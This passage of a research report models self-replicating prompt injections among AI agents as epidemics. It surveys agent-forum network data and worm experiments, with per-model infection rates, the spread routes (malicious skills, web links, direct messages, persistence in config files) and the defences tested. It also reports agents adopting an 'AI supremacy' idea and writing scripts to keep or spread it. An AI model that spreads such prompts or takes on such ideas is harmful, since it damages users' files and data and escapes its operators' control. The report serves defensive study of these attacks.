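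It also doesn't show whether the same people would infect many others every time. A person may infect dozens by attending one party on their most infectious day. *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* argues that such events account for much of the variation in COVID-19 transmission. It puts D at 0.1 to 0.3 when these events are included, but at about 1 for lasting differences between people. Only lasting differences would cause the most active spreaders to run out early, so a value of D taken from superspreading events would exaggerate how much this limits an epidemic.

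### What a failed introduction shows

Superspreading makes it hard to infer from failed introductions that an infection is below its epidemic threshold. Suppose ten separate introductions have all died out. If R were 1.5 and the offspring distribution were Poisson, the chance of this would be about 1 in 6,000, so R is probably lower. With the same R but D = 0.16, the chance would be 34%. Rejecting R = 1.5 at the usual 5% level would take four failures in a row with the Poisson distribution and 29 with D = 0.16. Rejecting R = 1.1 with D = 0.16 would take about 115.

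Outbreaks that die out are a biased sample, so tracing who infected whom in them does not solve the problem. With R = 1.5 and D = 0.16, the cases in such outbreaks cause only 0.69 new cases on average, and someone who studied only these outbreaks would conclude that R was well below 1. The same caution applies when self-replicating prompts die out in a few trials.

With the same R and D, each introduction would fail 90% of the time, but at least one of fifty independent introductions would succeed 99.5% of the time. That failure rate therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can easily release a prompt many times.

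Errors in the offspring distribution also matter more than you would expect from R alone. In *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2026) made small random changes to the distribution and measured how much the predicted chance of extinction shifted. When D was above 0.3, predictions were most sensitive near R = 1, as physicists would expect near a threshold. When D was 0.3 or lower, they were most sensitive at higher values of R, so an R well above 1 does not make the forecast reliable. The rare cases that infect dozens strongly affect the estimate of R, and a small sample may contain none of them.

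## Who reads what from whom among language-model agents?

A self-replicating prompt spreads only if one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input. The relevant network is therefore who reads whom, which depends on the channels agents use to exchange text. Researchers have studied only one of these channels, a public forum, in any detail.

### Six channels

The table includes retrieval stores, which are searchable collections of documents from which software picks passages for a model to read.

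| Channel | Who writes | Who reads | How long the text stays | Cost of one more reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Any agent allowed to contact the recipient | The recipient | Until the recipient's session ends, or longer if it keeps notes | One more message, unless the sender uses a mailing list |
| Shared inbox | Anyone who knows the address | Every agent that handles the inbox | Until someone deletes or archives it | None |
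| Retrieval store | People and agents with permission to add documents | Agents whose searches match the document | Until someone edits or removes it | Almost none |
| Tool server | Its operator, and whoever supplies the data it returns | Agents that connect to it | Until the operator or the data's owner changes it | A little computing time |
| Skill marketplace | Publishers of skills | Agents whose operators install the skill | In installed copies, even after the marketplace removes it | Almost none |
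| Agent forum | Any account | Any agent that opens the page | Often indefinitely, though it soon drops out of the main feed | Almost none |

Only direct messages normally use some of the sender's resources for each reader, so a fixed sending budget protects mainly against spread through them. The other channels mostly limit what agents read. A search returns only matching documents, and a forum shows most visitors only the newest or highest-ranked posts.

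Agents can often read from a hub without being able to write to it. Thousands of agents might install a malicious skill from a marketplace, but if none of them can publish skills there, the infection cannot return to the marketplace and reach more agents from there. On a tool server, only the operator can change the tool descriptions, but the tools may return support tickets or shared files that ordinary agents can edit.

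Agents can also end up with a communication channel that nobody planned. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had shared a message board during a test in July, though this was not a case of a prompt worm.

### Agents and the stores they share

We can model shared resources as a network whose nodes are agents and stores, with each link joining an agent to a store it uses. Newman analysed a similar case in 2002, a sexually transmitted disease spreading between men and women.

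Let T_write be the probability that an infected agent leaves a working copy of the prompt in a given store it uses. Let T_read be the probability that a given user of that store then becomes infected before someone removes the copy. An agent that caught the prompt from one store can carry it to the others it uses. Because agents with many stores are more likely to catch it, the average number of other stores is

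κ_agents = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1,

where k is the number of stores an agent uses. In the same way, a store that has just received the prompt has κ_stores other users on average, where k is now the number of users per store. One infected agent contaminates T_write × κ_agents stores, and each of these infects T_read × κ_stores agents, so

R = T_write × T_read × κ_agents × κ_stores.

Suppose 10,000 agents use two stores each. Then κ_agents is 4/2 − 1 = 1. If there are 100 stores with 200 users each, κ_stores is 199, and the threshold for T_write × T_read is 1/199, or about 0.005. Now suppose 100 stores have 150 users each and one more has 5,000. There are still 20,000 links, but κ_stores rises to about 1,360 and the threshold falls to about 0.0007.

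This second threshold applies to a large network with many such popular stores. If there is only one, the prompt can spread through it only once. Suppose T_write = 0.1 and T_read = 0.02, whose product of 0.002 is well above 0.0007, and each user of the popular store also uses one of the small ones. If the prompt gets into the popular store, it infects about 100 agents there. They contaminate about ten small stores, which infect about 30 more agents. The outbreak can keep growing through the small stores alone only if the product is above 0.01, so it ends at about 140 agents, or 1.4% of the total. It could go further if someone cleaned the popular store but still let infected agents write to it, because they could then contaminate it again.

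How long a text stays visible also affects the formula. The formula for κ_agents subtracts 1 because a second copy in the same store adds nothing while the first is still visible. If old entries quickly stop being visible, a second copy reaches new readers. In the example, κ_agents would then be 2 instead of 1, which would halve both thresholds.

Large stores may also have a lower T_read. Suppose agents read only the 50 newest entries, and a store with 25 times as many users receives entries 25 times as fast. Each entry then stays visible for 1/25 as long, which could cancel most of the advantage of having more users.

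### Reading widely and being widely read

An agent can read another agent's text without the other reading its own, so the network's links are directed. Each link points from writer to reader, the direction the text travels. For each agent, k_in is the number of agents whose text it reads, and k_out is the number of agents that read its text. Both have the same average, ⟨k⟩, because every link has one writer and one reader.

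An infection reaches an agent with probability proportional to k_in, and the agent then infects T × k_out others on average. Hence

R = T⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩.

If k_in and k_out are uncorrelated, ⟨k_in k_out⟩ equals ⟨k⟩² and R is T⟨k⟩, however heavy the tails of the two distributions are. Heavy tails lower the threshold only if agents that read from many others also tend to have many readers.

The next table compares three networks of 1,000 agents with an average degree of 10. In the second and third, any k_in or k_out not mentioned is 5, so both networks have the same distributions of k_in and k_out.

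| Network | ⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩ | Threshold for T |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent reads 10 others and has 10 readers | 10 | 0.10 |
| Ten agents read 505 others and have 505 readers | 257.5 | 0.004 |
| Ten agents read 505 others, and ten different agents have 505 readers | 7.5 | 0.13 |

The same applies to stores when the number of agents that write to a store differs from the number that read from it. κ_stores is then replaced by the average across stores of writers times readers, divided by the average number of writers. If each of 100 stores has 200 agents that both read from it and write to it, this ratio is 200. Adding a noticeboard that all 10,000 agents read but only one can write to raises the ratio to just 200.5. If all 10,000 could also write to the noticeboard, the ratio would be about 3,470.

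### Moltbook's hubs

The best-studied channel is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments and votes, grouped into communities called submolts. People are supposed only to watch. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these accounts may not belong to agents, because the forum apparently did little to check who ran them.

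Several groups collected data through the forum's public interface, and some seem to have missed most of the activity. The dataset that Li, Ma and colleagues used contained 122,438 posts by 4 February. Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts for the twelve days to 8 February. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers 57,465 posts, 101,500 comments and 11,874 agents for the 30 days to 26 February.

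Mukherjee and colleagues derived three networks from their data and fitted a power law to each. The exponent was 1.95 for a network of agents that joined in the same short bursts of activity, 2.77 for one based on agents and posts, and 2.83 for one based on communities. On an infinite random network, any exponent up to 3 would make the threshold vanish. But the p-values for the three fits were between 0.00 and 0.02, meaning data from a true power law would rarely deviate from it this much, so Mukherjee and colleagues advise against calling the networks pure power laws.

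Activity was still very uneven. The top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement but had only about 12% of the links in the first network.

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, downloaded all the posts they could access on 2 February and recorded who had replied to whom. Their network has 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed links, about as many as they would expect in a human network of that size. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of the incoming links, and well-connected agents tended to interact with poorly connected ones.

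Agents on Moltbook were more likely to form triangles than people in published data on human networks, and hubs were more likely to be linked to accounts with few links. Both tendencies were also stronger than in randomly rewired versions of the Moltbook network in which every agent kept its number of links. If the reading network has the same pattern, a formula based only on degrees probably underestimates the epidemic threshold, because hubs pass less to one another and some transmissions within triangles reach agents that already have the prompt.

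The most influential accounts on Moltbook changed from day to day. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) built a separate network of comments and replies for each day. They ranked agents by PageRank, which scores an agent highly if other high-scoring agents respond to it. They then looked for the largest gap in the ranking. Fewer than ten agents were above the gap on any day, and the group kept changing. A network built from a month of data makes these short-lived hubs look as if they all existed at once. Models in which a hub and its contacts reinfect one another for a long time therefore seem unsuitable for individual accounts on Moltbook.

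The lasting hub was a community called "general". It held 70% of the English-language posts that Li, Ma and colleagues analysed and about half of all posts in MoltGraph.

Figures from Price and colleagues give a rough idea of κ_agents and κ_stores. Their network has 12,039 links between 10,191 agents and the 759 communities where those agents had posted. Since 88% of the agents had posted in only one community, κ_agents may be small, but it is at least about 0.39. About 32 million pairs of agents had posted in the same community, so κ_stores is at least 2 × 32 million/12,039, or about 5,300. The threshold for T_write × T_read would then be at most about 0.0005.

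This estimate assumes that agents read only where they post and that communities work like the stores in the formula. An agent probably reads only a small part of a community with thousands of writers, so T_read could be tiny. Most of κ_stores also comes from "general", so the earlier warning about a single popular store applies.

### Do Moltbook's hubs both read and write?

An agent that comments on a post has probably read it, so text travels from the post's author to the commenter. Price and colleagues used comments on posts to build a network of 14,067 agents. Only about 1% of links ran in both directions, and no agent ranked in the top 20 both as a commenter and as a recipient of comments. This network looks like the third one in the earlier table, where hubs do little to lower the threshold.

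A few exceptions could change that. The account eudaemon_0 received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401. The network has about 109,000 links, and ⟨k⟩ is about 7.8. The ratio ⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩ would also be about 7.8 if reading and being read were unrelated. eudaemon_0 alone adds 423 × 401/109,000, or about 1.6, to that ratio. Senator_Tommy, which received comments from 288 agents but commented on posts by only 12, adds about 0.03. Nobody seems to have published the ratio for the whole network, so we don't know whether Moltbook's hubs raise or lower the threshold.

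*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports 366 strongly connected components in a smaller sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. A strongly connected component is a group whose members can all reach one another by following the links. The reported average degree and density imply a network of only about 380 agents, so almost every agent was in a group by itself and the network looks largely one-way.

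Ting and colleagues nevertheless suggest that information can travel efficiently between any two agents, because the average path was only 3.44 steps long. This claim seems hard to reconcile with so many separate components. A complete record would probably be less fragmented, since missing posts and comments break many of the paths by which text could return to an agent.

### What reply links leave out

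None of these studies recorded which agents read which posts. The most obvious gap is agents that read without replying. In MoltGraph, the "general" community had 114,580 subscribers, nearly ten times the number of agents in the whole dataset. But subscribers don't necessarily read the posts. Two other communities, "introductions" and "announcements", each had about 115,000 subscribers, which suggests that the forum subscribed new accounts automatically.

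Even for agents that reply, the reply links probably show only a small part of what they read, because an agent might read dozens of posts before answering one. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days. In its network of 5,981 agents, the median agent received replies from six others but replied to only one.

Limits on data collection cause studies to undercount readers, especially those of the most popular posts. Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post. The most discussed post in MoltGraph, a warning by eudaemon_0 that skill files are unsigned, had comments from 895 agents. That is more than twice the 423 commenters that Price and colleagues recorded across all of eudaemon_0's posts, though their data cover a shorter period.

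Using reply links also assumes that only the author of the post or comment directly above a comment could read it. Some very active agents in MoltGraph wrote more than 1,000 comments and no posts, so they would have no readers in a network of comments on posts, although anyone who opened those threads could have read their comments. Mukherjee and colleagues found that after some of these agents commented on a post, other agents nearly always commented on it too, and they interpret the earlier comments as triggers. But in the community where several of these agents were active, posts averaged 394 comments, so almost any comment would have had others after it.

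A reply doesn't prove that the agent read the post carefully, or at all. Holtz found that 34% of messages were exact copies of other messages, and seven templates made up 16%. Some of these messages advertised cryptocurrencies. Duplicates alone don't show whether agents copied a text after reading it or posted it because their operators told them to.

Commenting on a post also did not seem to influence what agents wrote later. Li, Li and Zhou compared up to 20 of an agent's posts before and after each comment, and the later posts were on average no more similar to the one the agent had commented on. This is weak evidence about self-replicating prompts, because an agent could repeat such a prompt once without changing the general content of its posts.

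Agents that read a forum without ever posting cannot spread a prompt there, but they may have access to email or a company's files and could spread it through those. A network based only on forum replies would miss both their infection and any spread through these other channels.

Which posts agents read also depends on the forum's ranking. Mukherjee and colleagues took 31 snapshots of its feeds, about 11 hours apart on average. At least 94% of the posts in their dataset appeared in none of them. Posts that attracted a burst of activity had about 3.4 times as much exposure as similar posts without one, or about twice as much when the researchers excluded accounts linked to the forum's maintenance. This doesn't show that the bursts caused the exposure, since an interesting post could attract both.

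### When agents check for new text

A direct message can trigger its recipient immediately, but a forum post has no effect until an agent reads it. Posts discussed in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* describe agents setting up timed jobs to avoid becoming dormant. Such an agent can miss a text that disappears between visits. If agents check a page every four hours and a text stays up for one hour, only a quarter of them can read it. If it stays up for a day, they can all read it, and the schedule only delays the infection.

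Holtz found that the median time to a post's first comment on Moltbook was 24 seconds, which he attributes to agents being always on. But the time to a first comment depends on how many agents check for new posts as well as how often each one does, so agents that are mostly inactive could produce the same median. For example, 415 agents would do so if each checked once every four hours, at random times, and always commented.

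In MoltGraph, the median delay before a reply was about 7 minutes in "announcements", 52 minutes in "general" and 20 hours in a cryptocurrency community. A single waiting time for all agents would therefore be a poor approximation. Price and colleagues found that 55% of posts appeared in six hours of the day, compared with 25% if posting were even. This may be because many agents follow their operators' daily routines.

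The median time between an account's first and last action was 2.5 minutes, partly because 46% of accounts acted only once. Fewer than a quarter were still active a day after their first action. An account that stops posting adds no new copies of a prompt to the forum, but its existing posts can still infect others, so the lifetime of a post may matter more than how long its author stays infected.

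### Networks that nobody has mapped

Ting and colleagues mention that Meta has since acquired Moltbook. The other studies have no data from after February 2026. They describe the forum's first weeks, when it was growing very quickly, so they may be a poor guide to how agents use it now.

There appear to be no public measurements of how many agents read from and write to each tool server, skill marketplace or company store. The Ox Security survey examined the components that agents can use, but not which agents use them. Download counts for skills would roughly indicate how many agents read them, but not how many of those agents can publish or edit skills. Companies could calculate κ_agents and κ_stores for their own systems from access logs if the logs record which agents read and wrote each document.

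## What have experiments with self-replicating prompts measured?

Access logs can show which agents read which documents, but not how often an agent that reads a self-replicating prompt passes it on. The rates measured in experiments range from zero to 100%, partly because researchers count different things as infection. An agent contributes to an epidemic only while it would still pass the prompt on. Some researchers instead check whether the agent has adopted an idea, and others also require it to carry out a harmful task.

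### The first demonstrations

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented Morris II, a worm named after one that disrupted the internet in 1988. IBM's *Peneliti mengembangkan 'worm' AI berbahaya yang menargetkan sistem AI generatif* describes how it spread between email assistants that store incoming mail in a searchable database and retrieve old messages when they draft a reply. Once a malicious email was in the database, the assistant could retrieve it and include its instructions in a reply, which infected the next assistant. The researchers tested the worm on ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaVA, an open model that accepts images. They showed that it could steal personal data and send spam, but only in a controlled environment and not on any publicly available email assistant.

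Gu and colleagues' *Agent Smith*, from the same year, simulated up to a million agents that could process images and found that a single image was enough to start exponential spread. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, also from that year, studied injected text passing between the agents of one system. Papadopoulos and colleagues classify both, like Morris II, as cases in which a shared memory does the copying. Such experiments can measure how fast a prompt spreads when copying is reliable, but they provide less evidence about agents that have to decide whether to copy it.

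Later researchers studied agents that keep files of instructions and notes and reload them in every session. *AgentWorm* points out that Morris II stopped spreading once the database returned other messages, whereas a prompt in one of these files can persist indefinitely.

### 2,250 attempts on working agent software

Zhang, Wei and colleagues first posted *AgentWorm* in March 2026 under the name *ClawWorm*. They tested an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. Several agents ran on one machine, each with its own files, and could communicate only through a simulated chat channel.

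At the start of each trial, a script infected one agent, which then tried to infect another without further help. It did so by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill, or sending the text directly. The text also included one of three harmful instructions: collect information about the victim's computer, waste the computer's resources, or fetch further instructions from the attacker. The researchers ran 50 trials of each combination of route and harmful instruction on each of five models, 2,250 in all. The infected agent could make up to three attempts per trial, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation.

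A trial counted as a success only if the target stored the text in its main configuration file, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and included the text in its answer to a routine message in a new channel. The target did all three in 63% of trials.

| Model | Web link | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
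| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most effective route on every model except Minimax-M2.5. GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted links and direct messages most of the time but accepted nearly every malicious skill.

The 63% is too low as a measure of epidemic spread in one respect, because an agent can pass a text on without carrying out the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 often stored the text but then refused to run its commands. It completed all three steps in 40% of trials but passed the text on in 55%. On average, the five models passed the text on in 73% of trials. This test only checked whether the agent's answer contained the text, not whether anyone who read the answer became infected.

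The rates also depend on the number of attempts. Averaged over the models, the first attempt succeeded in about 46% of trials, and two more attempts raised this to 63%. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, three attempts would succeed 84% of the time. Agents that refused once were therefore more likely than average to refuse again, presumably because some combinations of model, route and task rarely worked.

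The success rate in *AgentWorm* seems to depend on the harmful task, although the paper concludes that it does not. The rate was 69% for collecting information, 62% for wasting resources and 57% for fetching instructions. Each task had 750 trials, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. When GLM-5 received the text in a direct message, the rate was 62% for collecting information and 16% for fetching instructions.

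The researchers also tried an adapted version on Hermes Agent, an independently developed program that scans skills before installing them. With Minimax-M2.5, 57% of 60 trials succeeded, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw. The researchers expect lower rates outside the laboratory, where agents have other messages to handle and people may notice a strange request.

### How far does a prompt travel?

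A high success rate in a single step doesn't guarantee a long chain, because the text may change as agents pass it on. *AgentWorm* tested this with 90 chains, 30 for each of three routes, and followed them for up to five hops. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops and those that used web links averaged 4.1. On both routes, every agent received the same file or page. Chains that used direct messages averaged 3.0 hops, because each agent passed the message on in its own words. The instructions became vaguer and lost authority, so that an order from a coordinator might turn into a suggestion from a peer.

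Direct-message chains succeeded at 74% of the hops they attempted. These chains seem to have run on the study's default model, Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five. In the single-step trials, that model was infected by nearly every direct message and passed it on, so the drop to 74% probably happened because the text degraded as it moved along the chain. The chains would presumably have been shorter on a less compliant model.

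None of the infected agents removed the prompt on its own. In another 90 trials, the prompt was always still in the configuration file after five restarts. Recovery therefore depends on the operator, at least for prompts that get into this kind of file.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested whether a prompt could spread from one kind of agent software to another. They used three open-source frameworks, which they did not name because the developers were still fixing the weaknesses. A single message infected a chain of three agents within each framework, and also a chain of three that crossed between frameworks. Nobody had to click on anything, because the software ran the agents at regular intervals and gave them their stored tasks, which now included the malicious text.

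The study reports success rates of 100% for both single hops and longer chains on two fairly small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but does not give the number of trials. Ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 75%, and three out of three with one of about 37%. The study shows that such chains are possible across different software, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they succeed.

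### An idea in a team of six

Papadopoulos and colleagues, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, EPFL and Anthropic, published their experiments in August 2026. They chose texts that had spread well in preliminary tests, so the rates are for unusually successful texts.

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. Five were ordinary coding agents that could edit files, run commands and message one another. The sixth started out infected and could only send messages. It promoted one of four kinds of idea: the welfare of AI systems, the welfare of whales, the supremacy of a particular country, or the supremacy of AI over humans.

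At the end, each agent learned that its working context was about to be erased and had one last chance to write in its memory file. Another language model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning that the file clearly advocated the idea. This definition measures adoption better than transmission, because an agent could write an enthusiastic note about whales without having told anyone else about them.

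The benign ideas generally spread better than the harmful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted only the benign ones, while Gemini 3 Flash adopted both kinds. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B also adopted the idea of AI supremacy, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Gemini agents infected with that idea often wrote scripts to keep it in place or spread it further, but they sent network commands in only one of 20 trials.

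When the first agent could contact all the others, it did much of the spreading itself, so the researchers also ran a version in which it could reach only one teammate, who could reach the rest. Adoption was low because the idea usually did not spread from that teammate to the others. Counting infected agents in a fully connected team can therefore make an idea look more contagious than it is.

### Meetings between strangers

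To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs. Each agent had its own computer environment and ten turns to act and exchange messages. After the meeting, the software erased the conversation, so only the agent's files could carry the infection into its next meeting. One of these files, modelled on OpenClaw, described the agent's personality and purpose. The agent could edit this file, and the software loaded it into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

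At every hop, the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings, divided evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. The fraction of new partners that became infected therefore estimates the chance of transmission per meeting. An agent counted as infected if its files contained the text's content and would probably lead it to spread the text when it next became active.

The researchers loosened this definition for one test of ideas over ten hops. An agent stayed in the chain as long as it had stored something it was likely to pass on, even if the original idea was gone. They used separate questions to measure how much of the idea was left. In some chains the idea faded while the infection rate held steady. One text about American dominance turned into one about the agents' own computing infrastructure. Whether such a chain has died out depends on whether survival requires keeping the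 original idea or only continuing to pass something on.

Four other texts contained instructions for an action, ranging from writing an advertisement into a file to deleting the user's files. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant through the fifth, because agents mostly copied the text word for word. A fifth text, designed to steal secrets, had some success on Gemini but failed on Haiku.

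The place where an agent stored the text made a large difference:

| Spreading agent | Partner infected | Spreader failed to pass it on | Partner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Text in the file loaded into the system prompt | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Text in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88% of infected agents stored the text in the file loaded into the system prompt. The other 12% put it elsewhere, and most of them failed to pass it on. They did not see the text automatically when they woke up, so they often overlooked or ignored it.

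Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from how often the agents tried. Agents with the text in their system prompt made a real attempt in 77% of meetings, and 71% of those attempts succeeded. The others made one in about 31% of meetings, and roughly 55% of those attempts succeeded. The comparison is not controlled, because the agents chose where to store the text, and those that kept it out of the system prompt may have found it less convincing to begin with.

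Zha and Wang report that text loaded into the system prompt was less effective than text loaded into the user's part of the conversation, though they give no figures for the difference. This does not contradict the other study's result, because in both cases the software loaded the text and the agent saw it without having to look for it. Both studies found that a stored prompt is dangerous when the software automatically puts it back in front of the model.

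Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran the four action texts for 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each hop, and all four were still spreading at the end. They let the text persist only in the system-prompt file, which made changes easier to follow but the setting less realistic. Two of the texts accumulated changes, while most surviving copies of the other two were identical to the original. When they retested the surviving versions in 50 meetings each, some of the altered ones infected more partners than the originals had.

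### Which agents resist?

A model's general capability poorly predicted its resistance. In the paired meetings, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers placed the text in its system-prompt file, the model removed it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its personality file was empty.

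Resistance depended on the content as well as the model. GPT-5.4 rejected AI supremacy in the coding team but passed along action texts in the paired meetings. Haiku rejected openly harmful ideas but spread all four action texts, including the one that deleted files. A single susceptibility value for each model would not capture these differences.

The comparison between models is also somewhat uneven, because Papadopoulos and colleagues selected most of the texts for their success on Haiku or Gemini 3 Flash. Other models might be more susceptible to texts selected for them. The researchers did search for texts that would spread on Sonnet 4.6 and found none, even with an empty personality file. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so a test of Sonnet's immunity by another organisation would be valuable.

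Agents without a job or a defined personality were also more easily infected. Coding tasks reduced the spread somewhat, mainly because infected agents focused on their project files and did not pass the text on. Agents were more suspicious when told that they were on a social network for agents. Most agents in these experiments had little to do except talk to a stranger, which probably raised the infection rates.

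### Warnings, permissions and sandboxes

A one-paragraph warning in the system prompt stopped the action texts almost completely. It described texts that try to spread themselves and told the agent not to comply with such requests or pass them on. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried more than 150 texts over 15 rounds, searching for one that could overcome the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond the first hop, and the best one made that hop only about 5% of the time.

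Warnings were much less effective in *AgentWorm*, which took their wording from advice that OpenClaw users had published. In 180 trials of each warning on four models, general advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside content as data rather than instructions lowered it to 53%, and explicitly banning changes to configuration files at the request of outsiders lowered it to 37%. These warnings may have been weaker because they did not describe self-replicating text. But the two studies also used different models, and the agents in *AgentWorm* could make repeated attempts and recommend malicious skills. The near-total immunity in the other study may not carry over to those conditions.

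OpenClaw's own controls were more reliable. Sandboxing, which confines an agent's actions to a temporary environment, reduced the success rate to zero on all four models because changes to the configuration file disappeared when the session ended, whatever the model did. Restricting the commands an agent could run also reduced the official success rate to zero, but only because it blocked the harmful task. The self-replicating prompt still got into the configuration file in 75% of trials, and agents passed it on in 70%.

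Few operators seem to use sandboxing, the effective control. The researchers collected 104 public OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and could analyse 82. None of those 82 enabled sandboxing. People who publish their configuration files may not be typical, so the share of all operators who use sandboxing could be higher.

Discarding changes to files may not prevent all spread. In one of the frameworks that Zha and Wang tested, an agent that could not write files could not store the text permanently but could still pass it on. Turning off only messaging left the agent infected but unable to spread the text. Turning off both stopped the attack but also prevented much of the agent's ordinary work.

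Zha and Wang therefore propose restricting sequences of actions instead of single permissions. A worm of this kind needs an agent to write untrusted text to a file, read it back into the model later, and then do something risky, such as sending a message. Their system labels untrusted text and everything the model writes after reading it. It then keeps labelled files out of any model that still has permission to take risky actions. If untrusted text arrives directly, for instance in a message, the system withdraws those permissions. They prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules, provided the software detects every time the model reads untrusted text and never loses a label. In tests on one framework, the system blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated.

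### From private messages to a forum

In paired meetings, an infected agent has its partner's full attention, which a forum post rarely gets. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook and let six agents fill it with posts. They then gave a new agent access to the forum, with the malicious text as the latest post. If the agent became infected, they erased its conversation, moved the forum's clock forward two hours, and checked whether it would write a post that infected the next agent.

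Extensive searches found no text that spread beyond the first new agent by persuasion alone. Some posts infected their first reader, on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. But that agent's post mixed the message with themes from other posts on the forum, and the diluted version infected no other agents.

The only partial success combined a post with ordinary software. Agents that followed the post's advice ran an installation script that replaced their system-prompt file with an infected one, so they did not have to copy the text accurately. This worked for one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, but failed on Haiku. The researchers did not test further hops.

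In some ways, the malicious post could spread more easily on the imitation forum than on the real one, because it was always the newest post and had little competition. But spreading may have been harder in another way, because returning infected agents often recognised the same few names, which may have made them less likely to repeat the message.

### Products and real outbreaks

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that an internal testing system called GPT-Red had also found self-replicating prompts in simulated agent environments, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In OpenAI's examples, agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files. The company compared the texts to a computer worm but saw no effects outside the simulated tools, and it plans to train future models to resist them. The finding suggests that automated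 testing can find such prompts, but without a success rate it doesn't help estimate how contagious they are.

To look for spread outside experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts from before 19 March 2026. Removing a spam campaign for a crypto token left about 700,000 posts, and filtering for keywords related to copying, changing an agent's instructions or prompt injection left about 35,000. They then used a language model to pick out roughly 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed to be attempts to start something self-spreading. Finally, they looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or general content.

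In several groups of similar posts that at first looked like outbreaks, one or a few accounts had written most of the posts. The most prominent group promoted a community on the forum and asked readers to repeat the invitation. Seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals wrote most of its posts. Some other agents repeated the invitation, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. The text had apparently infected some readers directly without spreading further from them.

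An invented religion called Crustafarianism came closest to being an exception. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting for a while after that agent slowed down. Some posts contained an installation command that replaced an agent's files with the religion's teachings, but agents other than the main author wrote fewer than ten of these. The religion had also attracted attention on the wider internet, so some of the activity may have come from people who told their agents to join.

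The researchers found no evidence of very successful spread and concluded that there had probably been none on Moltbook. Their method was suited to finding large outbreaks with recognisable wording. It could have missed text that agents rephrased at each step or text that contained no explicit request to copy it, and it could not detect prompts spreading through private email or company files.

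## What reproduction number do the experiments imply?

Most of the experiments measured how often an infected agent infects another agent it meets. But *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2026) defines R over the entire infectious period, so R also depends on how many agents an infected agent can reach before somebody cleans it up. Hardly anyone has measured that number.

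### Five factors

For AI agents, R is roughly the product of five factors:

R = n × p_pass × p_read × p_adopt × s.

| Factor | Meaning | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of other agents that an infected agent could reach before clean-up | None from agents in ordinary use |
| p_pass | Chance that it sends a given one of them a working copy | 77% if the text was in its system prompt, about 31% otherwise (Papadopoulos and colleagues) |
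| p_read | Chance that the other agent reads the copy | Close to 100% by design in paired meetings, unknown in most other channels |
| p_adopt | Chance that a susceptible reader adopts the text and becomes a source | 71% and roughly 55% in the same two cases |
| s | Share of agents that are susceptible | Rates for single models, but no figure for the mix of agents in use |

If agents meet through shared stores, the product κ_agents × κ_stores plays the part of n.

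Each probability has to be measured among the cases that got past the previous step, or the same failure may be counted twice. For example, the 63% success rate in *AgentWorm* is an average over five models, some of which often refused. Multiplying it by the share of agents that are susceptible would count those refusals again.

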